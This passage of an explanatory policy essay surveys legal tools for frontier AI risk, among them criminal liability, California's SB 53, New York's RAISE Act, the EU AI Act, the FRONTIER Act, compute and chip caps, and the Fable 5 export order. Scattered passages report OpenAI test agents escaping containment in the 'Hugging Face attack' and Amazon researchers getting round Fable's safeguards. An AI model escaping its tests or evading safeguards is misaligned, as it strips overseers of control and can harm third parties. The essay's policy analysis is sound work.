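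A legislature that wanted to attach long prison sentences to such a rule would probably have to require proof of personal fault. The Supreme Court has mostly limited crimes without a guilty mind to regulatory offences with modest punishments, and Park was fined only $250. Australia's workplace manslaughter laws, which Slabe helped introduce as a policy adviser, offer a model. Under them, officers can face up to 25 years in prison when negligence causes a death at work.

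### What a conviction would add

A criminal court can fine a company, order it to withdraw a model, or put it on probation and make it run a safety programme under supervision. But a civil court can also order a developer to change how it works, and California is already seeking an injunction against OpenAI in a civil case. Condemnation is harder to get from a civil court, and so is the threat of prison for executives, if the legislature provides for it. Slabe also hopes for a public trial of the company's safeguards, but a company can avoid trial by pleading guilty, as TD Bank did in 2024 over its failure to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme.

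The offence would still apply only after harm had occurred. It might not even have covered the Hugging Face attack, because a threshold high enough to exclude minor accidents could also exclude a near miss. If the agents in the hospital example had copied a few files at a cost of $300,000, the developer would have committed no crime, however careless it had been. A lower threshold would catch more near misses but also more trivial incidents. An endangerment offence for AI developers would deal with near misses more directly, because prosecutors could act on the risk alone. Slabe would also allow strict liability for breaches such as releasing a model without a required audit. Some people would go further and make it a crime to train a very large model without a licence.

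A failure-to-prevent offence can still affect what companies do before an accident, because a company's defence would depend on precautions it had already taken. Cohen and colleagues already advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, the containment they relied on and who approved it. Keeping such records could make managers think harder about a test. Lawyers could also prepare the records while the engineers carry on as before, and a jury would have to decide which had happened.

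Slabe rejects strict criminal liability because convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction carries and discourage useful work. On this view, a responsible developer "would have little to worry about", but that is too reassuring. Nobody has settled what precautions are reasonable for the most capable models, and a jury that has just heard about a disaster may find almost any precaution inadequate. If the jury instead accepts ordinary industry practice as sufficient, the offence has the same weakness that Weil sees in negligence.

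Convictions would probably be rare, as Slabe concedes they are for offences like these. On this argument, though, the purpose is to change industry practice and attitudes to risk, rather than to increase prosecutions. If a company improves its containment because it fears a trial, the law has worked even if no trial takes place. But executives have to believe that prosecutors could bring a case. OpenAI cooperated with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, whereas a prosecutor might have to prove beyond reasonable doubt what the agents did, against a company fighting the charge.

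## The case for regulating models before deployment

Slabe's offence would apply only once an AI system had done enough harm to cross a threshold, whereas regulation before deployment makes a developer take precautions even if nothing has gone wrong. In a 2024 newspaper article, *Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI*, Ramakrishnan suggested that detailed regulation might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 they were emerging, and Ramakrishnan had gradually come to support regulation before deployment, thinking it was becoming untenable to rely mainly on lawsuits and penalties after the fact.

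### What lawsuits leave undone

Damages cannot compensate people who have died, and the threat of damages cannot make a company careful about harm that exceeds what it could pay. Other harms never reach a court, sometimes because the victims cannot tell whose AI was involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that election interference can damage a country without causing the concrete injury or property loss that tort law compensates. When someone can sue, the developer will probably have replaced the model several times before the court reaches a final judgment.

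How well liability deters a developer also depends on that developer's estimate of the danger. Suppose five developers have built similar models, each with a 2% chance of causing a disaster, but their private estimates range from 0.2% to 5%. The developer that believes 0.2% expects to pay the least in damages, so it releases its model while the others hesitate. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins the auction. A rule requiring the same precautions from all five would not depend on their estimates.

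A company that has already caused a ruinous accident may have even less reason to be careful. If a developer worth $50 billion expects to owe $80 billion when a case ends in three years, its shareholders will lose everything unless it earns a great deal first. They have nothing more to lose from a second accident, so rushing out a riskier model may be their best hope. Ramakrishnan calls this gambling for resurrection, and doubts that the prospect of a government bailout would fully prevent it, because the executives would still expect to lose their wealth and position if the company failed.

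Ramakrishnan's most important argument is that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers. The worst risks, such as models escaping human control or helping people make biological weapons, are still poorly understood, so learning about them may be the most urgent task in governing AI. Legislatures could try to fix this disincentive within liability law by adding extra damages when a developer failed to investigate a harm or hire independent evaluators, or by making directors personally liable after a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan thinks these ideas deserve consideration but probably would not be enough, because all of them require somebody to win a lawsuit first.

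### Publishing a safety plan

The mildest form of regulation requires developers to publish a plan for managing dangerous capabilities. California adopted this requirement in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and which took effect in January 2026.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. Such a company must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it decides which capabilities could be catastrophic, how it assesses models for them, what safeguards it applies and how it protects unreleased models from theft. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Because the law uses "deploy" only for giving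 a model to outsiders, it has a separate requirement for internal use. The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from that use, normally every three months.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's main duties. Violations include publishing nothing, making misleading statements about catastrophic risk and breaking the company's own framework. Employees who work on safety can report serious dangers to the authorities, and the company may not retaliate. But SB 53 does not require the framework to be adequate, so a developer could comply by promising very little and keeping that promise.

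California had already tried to require more with SB 1047. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of computing to train, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sought damages if a developer's carelessness caused such a disaster. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

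New York's RAISE Act also became milder. The legislature first passed a version that required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, with penalties of $10 million to $30 million (Salib 2025, *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. On March 27, 2026, she signed the amendments, which replaced much of the text with that of California's law. The maximum penalty is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

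The two laws differ. New York's amended text, printed in January (New York State Senate, 2026), requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, while California's requires a description of how it "approaches" them. New York also gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. In May 2026 its Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, introduced another bill (New York State Senate, 2026) that would have the department set minimum standards for the frameworks, which would restore part of what the amendments removed.

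### Reporting incidents

Incident reporting lets the government learn that something has gone wrong, ideally before the same weakness causes greater harm. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. New York will allow 72 hours once the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. Both require a report within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Failing to report can bring the same penalties as failing to publish a framework.

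OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack under these definitions. A bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would close much of this gap. It would count any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody gets hurt, along with any theft of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that someone would need to run a copy. Developers would have 72 hours to report incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

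Suppose OpenAI had realized on July 5, when it took a compromised system offline, that it had lost control of its agents. This bill would have required it to report that by July 8, three days before the date Hugging Face gives for the attack. Officials would have had little time to respond, but around the time it was restarting the tests, OpenAI would at least have had to tell them what had happened. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a developer could argue that an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website was never out of control.

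### Independent audit

Developers write their own plans and reports, so the next step is for outsiders to check them. California requires companies only to describe how they use third parties. Earlier proposals there would have required audits, according to the law firm Steptoe. The FRONTIER Act would require them nationally, with different audits for companies of different sizes.

The bill defines a "large" developer as one that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Every year it would have to hire an auditor to check whether it followed its own framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and payment could not depend on the findings. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would also have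 to hire an assessor licensed by the government. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that the assessor would judge both whether the company's safety practices were adequate and whether it followed them.

A developer's framework might say that it will check every three months whether its agents can reach the internet. A compliance auditor would approve if the developer made those checks, but a licensed assessor could object that three months is far too long when agents run every day.

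The assessor would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the company at the same time so that managers could not hold back a bad report. The company would then have two weeks to say what it planned to do. It could owe up to $1 million for refusing access, missing a report or misrepresenting its response. Each further day would count as a new violation, so 100 days of refusal could cost up to $100 million. The bill lists no penalty for refusing to make a change that the assessor recommends. It leaves regulations to specify when corrective action is compulsory, so much of the assessor's power would depend on those regulations.

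In the bill, "adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A hypothetical model worth $200 billion to society with a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $100 billion. Some people would object to anyone running that risk. The assessor would also have to estimate the 1%, as Weil would ask a jury to do, but could revise the estimate every six months and would have access to the company's records and staff.

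The developer would choose and pay its assessor, which gives assessors a reason to be lenient. But the government could revoke an assessor's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unacceptably risky. Victims of a disaster would have almost no claim against the assessor, because the bill gives licensed assessors immunity except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

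### Required tests

American laws mostly let developers decide how to test their models, then require them to disclose what they did. The EU's AI Act requires capability evaluations for the largest general-purpose models. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, explain that the Act calls these "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the high-impact capabilities that qualify it. That threshold is a tenth of the American one. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model based on factors such as its autonomy, its benchmark performance and how many businesses use it.

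Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including by having testers try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance and can run its own evaluations. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine these developers followed in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

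The nearest American equivalent is an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. It set up federal reviews of new frontier models, Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call, but companies may decline to take part. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, and these might include particular tests. A testing rule can only be as good as the available tests, and it must specify what happens when a model does badly. The EU tells developers to reduce the risk but gives them considerable freedom in how they do it.

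### Permission and the power to stop a model

The strongest tool is a licence requirement. Before training or releasing a model, a developer would have to show a regulator that doing so was safe enough and get permission. Going ahead without permission would be illegal even if no harm followed, as with new drugs in the United States.

None of the four laws and bills requires such approval. The FRONTIER Act looks closest to doing so, since a large developer would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop or operate a frontier model. But the statement would contain only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill would not let officials reject one because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file would be $10,000 a day. New York has a similar filing duty, with a penalty of $1,000 a day (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*).

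A regulator could instead let developers proceed without permission but keep the power to stop them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". In an urgent case, the Secretary could issue a provisional order immediately. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days unless a final order replaced it. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed could be prosecuted before a disaster occurred and imprisoned for up to ten years.

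It is uncertain whether the Secretary could have used this power against OpenAI in early July. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Agents that had escaped from a test might have attacked a hospital system or a power grid, but the evidence at the time was of a compromised internal system, so a cautious Secretary might have waited. Acting too eagerly could also do harm, because courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. The bill tries to limit political misuse by requiring written reasons and notice to Congress within three days. It would also bar the president and other officials from using any other power to halt a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

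The European Commission has a comparable power over models on the EU market. It can require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine one that refuses. California and New York can penalize a company for failing to make required disclosures or for breaking its own plan, but their frontier laws do not let officials stop a release.

| Measure | Which developers owe the main duties | Maximum penalty | Can officials stop a release? | Status |
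|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million annual revenue | $1 million per violation | No | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million annual revenue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| AI Act (EU) | Presumed above 10^25 operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
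| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Over 10^26 operations, with more duties as revenue and spending rise | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Yes, if a catastrophic risk is imminent | Bill introduced July 2026 |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. It went to two House committees the same day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September, and there has been no sign since that Congress has passed it. Even if it passed, developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. It would also displace some state laws on the same subjects.

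### Regulating companies instead of models

All four measures use training compute to decide which models to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate by company instead, and their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. Dean Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy after co-writing the paper.

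The proposal partly reflects doubts about whether training compute is a good guide to danger. But Ball and Ramakrishnan also think many of the risks do not come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold. The Hugging Face attack fits this argument well, because the danger came from how OpenAI ran its tests as well as from what the models could do.

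American law often regulates medicines by examining each drug, and banks by supervising the whole company. This is because a drug stays much the same after its maker ships it, while a bank's products can become dangerous overnight because of something the bank does elsewhere. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank.

Company-based regulation would also avoid disputes over when an altered model counts as a new one. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, and a company's lawyers can dispute what that means. Under company-based regulation, the developer could instead report at regular intervals on any new dangerous capabilities it had found, and sooner if it was about to do something likely to increase the danger. The developer also could not escape regulation by failing to look for those capabilities, as it might if the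 law covered only models already known to be dangerous.

A developer might try to stay below the $1 billion threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already treat closely related companies as one in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be obvious when only a few companies are at the frontier. They have no good answer if dangerous capabilities become cheap, because a small company could then build a model that helped people make biological weapons while spending far less than $1 billion. They would still want special rules for the largest developers, but those rules would no longer be enough.

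Company-based regulation can be light or strict. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear power plants undergo, and take no position beyond supporting some form of meaningful disclosure.

The American measures already combine the two approaches, since they count a company's revenue as well as the compute behind its models. But a revenue test can miss a well-funded company. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors, spent all of it on research and sold almost nothing would not count as a large developer under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the FRONTIER Act. It would have to make some basic disclosures and report incidents, but it would not need a framework or an audit. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover this laboratory because it is based on spending.

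### What regulation would cost, and who could afford it

The thresholds in these laws address much of the concern that regulation protects large companies from smaller rivals. If compliance cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, it would take up 2% of a $1 billion research budget but two-thirds of a $30 million one. A law that exempts the smaller company gives it an advantage over the larger one. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, makes the same point about sparing start-ups.

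Salib, who is sceptical of most AI regulation, defended SB 1047 and the original RAISE bill partly because very few start-ups spend $100 million on training, and those that do can probably afford to write a safety plan and follow it. Both bills also let developers choose their own precautions, so they could pick those that interfered least with their work. Critics complained that words like "unreasonable" were vague and that a state attorney general would have too few staff to enforce the rules well. Salib answered that people could say the same of almost any law, and that rejecting a decent bill usually leaves no law at all.

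Rules about how people use AI can cost more than rules for developers, because they apply to far more businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm influences who sees the advertisement. Regulating uses, as Howard prefers, could therefore burden more small firms than SB 53 does, though a use-based law could be much narrower than the Texas bill.

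Large companies may still shape the rules to suit themselves. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists Anthropic as a supporter of SB 53, while two industry groups opposed it and three more wanted amendments. Anthropic's support may show that the law is reasonable, or that it requires little of a company that already publishes a safety framework. There may also be too few qualified people to carry out audits. The FRONTIER Act allows for this by delaying the adequacy reviews until a year after the government has licensed the first assessor with the capacity to take on a client.

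The objection about market concentration is much stronger against licences. A developer that has to wait three months for a licence loses three months of sales, even if it gets one. OpenAI or Google could rely on revenue from existing products, but a new company with a single model might run out of money. Exempting small developers helps only until one of them builds a model powerful enough to need a licence, which is when it would begin to compete with the leaders.

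Regulators of aviation software demand detailed documentation and independent checks, and Kierans and colleagues argue that these requirements have helped innovation by making liability more predictable. Aviation is a less encouraging example for competition, because two companies build most of the world's large passenger jets. The enormous cost of designing an aircraft probably explains much of that concentration, and training a frontier model is also extremely expensive, with or without a regulator.

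## The case for controlling large training runs like drugs or weapons

People who compare frontier AI to drugs or weapons would make it illegal to train a very large model without permission, or even to own enough chips to train one. Some would send offenders to prison. They want the law to apply before a model is released because, as soon as a dangerous model exists, its developer could lose control of it or a thief could copy it.

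### Crimes that need no victim

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules according to their medical use and potential for abuse. Heroin is in Schedule I, for drugs with no accepted medical use, and morphine is in Schedule II. Anyone who makes, distributes or prescribes a scheduled drug must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration, which also sets yearly production quotas for Schedule I and II drugs. It is a crime to make a scheduled drug without registration, or to possess one without a prescription or other authority. The prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone took the drug or was hurt by it.

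These crimes still require a guilty mind, but one that is easier to prove. In a drug case, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew about the drug. In the Florida investigation, by contrast, they need to find somebody at OpenAI who wanted to help a gunman. If it were a crime to train a model above a certain size without a licence, they would only have to show that executives knew how large the training run was. A company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a run would almost certainly know its size, and its chip orders and electricity bills would be evidence. The drawback is that a court could convict a developer whose model would never have harmed anyone.

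Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a bomb. Inspectors use these quantities to determine how small a loss they must be able to detect. A country may lawfully hold more, and Japan has several tonnes of plutonium under inspection. A country breaks the rules if it hides material or diverts it to weapons, even if it never builds a bomb.

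### Why a ban has to name precursors

Some campaigners want a worldwide ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across all kinds of thinking. Hernández (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, objects that many proposals define AGI as any AI that could lead to human extinction. A law that depends on that outcome can take effect only when it is too late to enforce. A regulator could decide beforehand that a model might cause extinction, but the developer would dispute that decision, and a criminal court would struggle to convict anyone under such a vague rule.

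Hernández thinks courts can manage with a blurred line between murder and manslaughter because society can survive their mistakes. Companies would also look for gaps in an AGI ban, as multinationals do in tax law. Hernández guesses that multinationals get away with about 80% of what tax law is meant to prevent. The EU's AI Act already bans selling or using AI systems for some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but companies can still build these systems, and the usual penalty is a fine. Hernández wants the law to specify measurable precursors, as nuclear controls do, and to impose liability without proof of intent. One model for this is American export-control law, which imposes civil penalties for supplying restricted software without a licence whatever the supplier intended, although a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation.

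Hernández would base the thresholds on what a model can do, such as copying itself without help, acquiring resources on a large scale or systematically deceiving people. These are examples, not a draft law. Hernández expects policymakers to choose compute limits instead, because compute is easier to measure, and expects companies to design around those limits.

Capability thresholds are hard to apply before training because a developer usually finds out what a model can do only afterward, when the forbidden model already exists. Drug laws would have the same problem if chemists couldn't tell which drug they were making until the reaction was over. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit capabilities but propose limiting compute instead, because nobody can confidently predict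 capabilities before training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at every kind of thinking, would probably kill everyone if built with present methods. A law could use compute, though it is only a rough guide to danger, to decide who needs permission to train a model, and then use capability evaluations to decide who may keep and run it.

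### Triggers, monitors and penalties

The idea of a worldwide limit goes back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Proposals differ widely on where control should begin. Avin, in *AI Regulation*, would have a national regulator set risk categories for planned models according to their expected capabilities. A developer would need a licence, or approval from a recognized peer review, to train a high-risk model, and nobody could train a very-high-risk one. The developer would start with a small version, let outsiders test it at each increase in size, and stop if it behaved dangerously in unexpected ways. This partly solves the timing problem if dangerous abilities appear gradually.

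Anthony Aguirre would add a hard cap. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* sets it at 10^27 operations in training, ten times California's threshold, and 10^20 operations a second when a model runs. Below the cap, more capable models would need stricter licences. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval, and nobody could use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. The limits are so far apart because Aguirre's cap is a backstop against superintelligence, with licences and liability to deal with lesser systems, while Scher and colleagues want to halt progress in general AI, possibly for decades.

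Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), would also restrict ownership of chips. In *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, a short answer on the book's website, they suggest making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. Nine would cost at least $270,000, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. They would rather set the limit too low and hamper some interesting projects than set it too high, which they think would lead to everyone's death. Scher and colleagues draw the line at 16 H100s or the equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

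A limit on chips helps enforce a limit on training. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations, two years to reach 10^24, and two centuries to reach California's threshold of 10^26. Anyone who wanted to break the training limit quickly would therefore need a larger cluster, which an inspector could look for before training began.

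The proposals differ in how they would enforce the limits. In Avin's plan, companies that rent out computing power would check who their customers were, auditors would review the models, and the police or security services would search for unlicensed runs. Aguirre would build much of the enforcement into the chips. A chip could be designed to connect only to chips in an approved group, or to stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its permission. Scher and colleagues don't trust the security of existing chips enough for this, so they want inspectors on site. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster above the limit into declared facilities, and would update their registers at least every 90 days. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve, in writing, any training run above 10^22 operations.

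The plans are much vaguer about penalties. Avin calls for a "serious criminal offense" without suggesting a sentence. Aguirre would impose strict liability, and in some cases personal criminal liability, for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Scher and colleagues leave each country to set penalties severe enough to deter its own researchers and companies. A country that broke the agreement could face sanctions, and other countries could go on to disrupt its project.

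| Proposal | Trigger | Monitor | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avin | Expected capabilities, sorted into risk categories | Regulator, auditors, compute providers and police or security services | Criminal liability for unlicensed training of very-high-risk models |
| Keep the Future Human | Hard caps of 10^27 operations and 10^20 a second, with licences below | Regulators, with controls built into chips | Strict liability, sometimes personal and criminal |
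| If Anyone Builds It | Owning more than about eight unmonitored H100s | Not specified | Illegal, but no penalty specified |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10^24 operations, approval above 10^22, clusters above 16 H100s in declared sites | American and Chinese inspectors and an international technical body | Domestic penalties for people and companies, sanctions or disruption for countries |

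Requiring a licence to train models might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could have obtained a licence, trained its models and still run the tests from which the agents escaped. A ban on training runs above 10^24 operations would probably have prevented the attack, but only by stopping OpenAI from training the models.

### Powers the US government already has

The United States already controls some AI hardware this way. A company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison regardless of what the buyer does with the chips. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveys what else a president could do without new legislation and concludes that existing powers are not enough to create a full licensing system.

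The most promising of these laws is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president collect information from industry and direct some production for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports on the training, security and safety testing of powerful models, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In theory, a president could go further and allocate scarce chips only to developers that met safety conditions. LawAI thinks this unlikely. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic officials used the act to get more masks and ventilators made, not to restrict anything. Congress must also keep renewing the act, and its 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025.

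In June 2026 the US government came closer than it ever had to treating an AI model as a weapon. On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

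The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence and takes effect without public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions the department cited. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by countries such as Russia and China. The other, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

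The order's legal weakness is that using a model may not be an export. Giving a foreign national the weights probably is, even inside the United States. But a user who sends a prompt doesn't receive the weights, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. *Harvard Law Review* finds this unconvincing, because programmers can also, with much effort, reconstruct source code from the finished version of a program, and the regulations do not treat showing a foreigner the finished version as an export. Legion Legaltech, a company that challenged the order in court on June 23, made a similar argument.

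The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said this made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the safeguards or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed a few minor software flaws that less capable models could also find.

On June 26 the government let a set of approved organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos again, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees return to it. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the new terms. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026), and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter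 that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests than before. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing.

The order got results quickly, without waiting for anyone to suffer harm. But Commerce never published a standard that other developers could use to determine which models needed a licence. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the government used export controls selectively against a company with which it was already in a dispute over military and surveillance uses of AI. If Anthropic is right that rival models could do the same things, the order resembled a drug law that restricted one manufacturer instead of the drug. Anthropic does want the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent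 process.

### How far the comparison holds

Chips are the part of AI that most resembles uranium. They are expensive and very hard to make, and a few companies dominate their production. Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and the electricity they use. Aguirre argues that chips are easier to control than uranium because a manufacturer can build locks into them.

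Seizing one copy of a trained model may achieve nothing, unlike seizing a kilogram of heroin, because anyone who has the weights can easily copy them. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of these, and they accept that governments could not stop people from using them. They want governments to act before anybody trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, because controlling how people used such a model would require more invasive measures. The Hugging Face attack suggests that governments are already late in acting against cyberattacks, though the damage it did was far from catastrophic.

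The computation needed to reach a given level of ability also falls to a third each year, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years to keep the same models out of reach. Before the end of the third year, it would be less than a single chip. A single invention can also make the limit outdated sooner. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, saved about two years' worth of computation by itself. The IAEA does not have this problem, because the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes slowly.

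For this reason Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. Precedents include an American law that makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone writes it down, even in private. Courts have not settled whether that law is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI research would be much harder to suppress, because millions of people know the basics. But perhaps only hundreds can build a frontier model, so the plan would track top researchers, interview them and monitor where they work. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but think a superintelligence controlled by a few people would be a greater threat to freedom.

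Models are also useful, which makes drugs a better comparison than bombs. Hospitals need morphine, so the law lets them have it under strict conditions. Scher and colleagues would similarly let people keep using existing models, and they encourage narrow AI for purposes such as medical diagnosis. But they would give up any benefits better general models might have brought, including in medicine. That is a good trade if their estimate of the danger is roughly right. A critic writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis rejects it, arguing that missiles and chemical weapons have done real damage while the threat from AI is imaginary. The Hugging Face attack was real, but it supports controlling hacking agents rather than halting AI research for decades.

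Drug and weapons laws also fail fairly often. People still buy heroin, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the worry is that many criminals will use AI to build weapons, a law that stops most of them is well worth having. Scher and colleagues, however, believe that nobody anywhere can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, a standard no drug or weapons law has met.

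### Moving abroad and competing with China

Aguirre concedes that a developer can usually escape a local ban by moving. But a frontier project is difficult to move because it needs huge amounts of computing hardware and electricity, and a willing host government. The countries that control the chip supply could refuse to sell to that government, and Scher and colleagues would deny AI chips to every country outside their proposed agreement. A country can also apply its rules to any model sold in its market, as the EU does, which puts pressure on companies that want European customers but not on those that plan to use their models only at home.

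China is the harder case because it already has strong developers. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If so, an American ban would delay the danger only slightly and give a rival the lead. Licences would reduce that lead by less. If every new American model had to wait three months for approval, a six-month lead would shrink to three months, which some people would accept in exchange for better safety. Controls can also drive away talent. Rozenshtein warns that if export law barred foreign employees from handling model weights, American companies would struggle to keep the researchers their lead depends on.

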